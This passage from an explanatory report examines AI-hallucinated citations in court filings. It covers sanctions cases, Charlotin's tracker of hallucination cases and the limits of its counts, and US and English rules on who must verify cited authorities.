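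- They cited a Supreme Court decision about notice to a creditor in a bankruptcy as support for a complaint about short deadlines and access to electronic filing.
- They claimed that the trial judge had imposed sanctions without a request from the other side. The city had filed a motion asking for them.

A lookup could have flagged the first two, but catching the third requires reading the decision. The fourth concerns the history of the case, so a checker that tests only legal citations would not check it.

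The court first noticed the problem from a footnote in the city's brief. It ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority, highlight the quotations, and explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused and called the order void. As LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out, the court therefore never found that AI had produced the errors. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs.

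The court also held that asking how lawyers checked a brief does not violate the confidentiality of their work. Brown (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations*, expects the ruling to encourage lower courts to ask. Lawyers could then answer by producing a record of the check, if they have one.

In the October 2026 case *Mercante v. Tarzia*, someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Alyssa Mercante sued Jeff Tarzia in December 2024, and PacerMonitor lists the case under libel, assault and slander. Lawyers trust the company behind the tool for research, so they may be less likely to check its output than a chatbot's.

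Adding reviewers doesn't help if each assumes that someone else has checked. FindLaw describes a case in which a federal judge found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 over one filing whose citations nobody had checked. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes another case, in which a junior lawyer filed unchecked AI research and the supervising lawyer believed that the firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw. Reviewers who rely on each other to check share an error in much the same way as two models that find the same holding plausible.

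### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known record of such failures, the public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 when Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, updated it on 17 May 2026. By 19 October it had 2,203, which works out to nearly five new entries a day since May. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition that it doesn't support, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

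These counts aren't error rates, partly because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Charlotin also includes a matter mainly when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so the counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, that the judge ignored, or that the lawyers corrected before a ruling. The growth may partly reflect judges checking more carefully. Each entry is a court matter, which can involve one bad citation or many. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

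The 42% figure probably underestimates how often hallucinations involve real authorities. A court can discover an invented case with one failed search, but it has to read a real case to discover that the case doesn't support the claim, so more errors involving real cases will go unnoticed.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. It acknowledges that this rate leaves out undetected errors and includes cases in which nobody used AI. If lawyers or litigants had used AI in 5% of the cases, the rate among those would be about one in 2,000, still counting only the errors that courts caught.

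### Who has to check

In American courts, whoever signs a filing has the duty to check it. Castel wrote in *Mata* that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file, and that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit adopted a stricter standard from the California court: a filing should contain no citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else.

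Courts differ on how much to punish a lawyer who signs a colleague's work. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that both the lawyer who drafted a filing and the local lawyer had violated their duties, but fined only the drafter. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal judge in Delaware likewise found three lawyers in breach and fined two of them $3,000. The judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

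Many judges have added rules of their own. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings in 2023, and hundreds of state and federal judges had followed by November 2025, as Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports. Statewide rules are developing more slowly. *Commit or Abstain?* gives the position in October 2026 for two large states:

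- California's Rule 10.430 has been in force since 1 September 2025. It requires the state's courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. It therefore concerns the courts' own use of AI and doesn't tell lawyers to check their filings.
- The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on honesty toward courts so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the amendment had not been adopted.
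- The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval on 26 June 2026 to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. They were still a proposal.

Another state, apparently Florida, has already amended its court rules to require filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

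England has reached a similar position through case law. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025 together with a second case, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI, and many of the cited cases did not exist.

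Litigants without a lawyer account for more than 60% of the American cases in LexBlog's count, so it matters whether a rule covers only lawyers or everyone who signs a filing. The Texas amendment would bind these litigants, but the California bar's would not. Signing a promise, however, doesn't train them to recognize when a real case doesn't support their argument.
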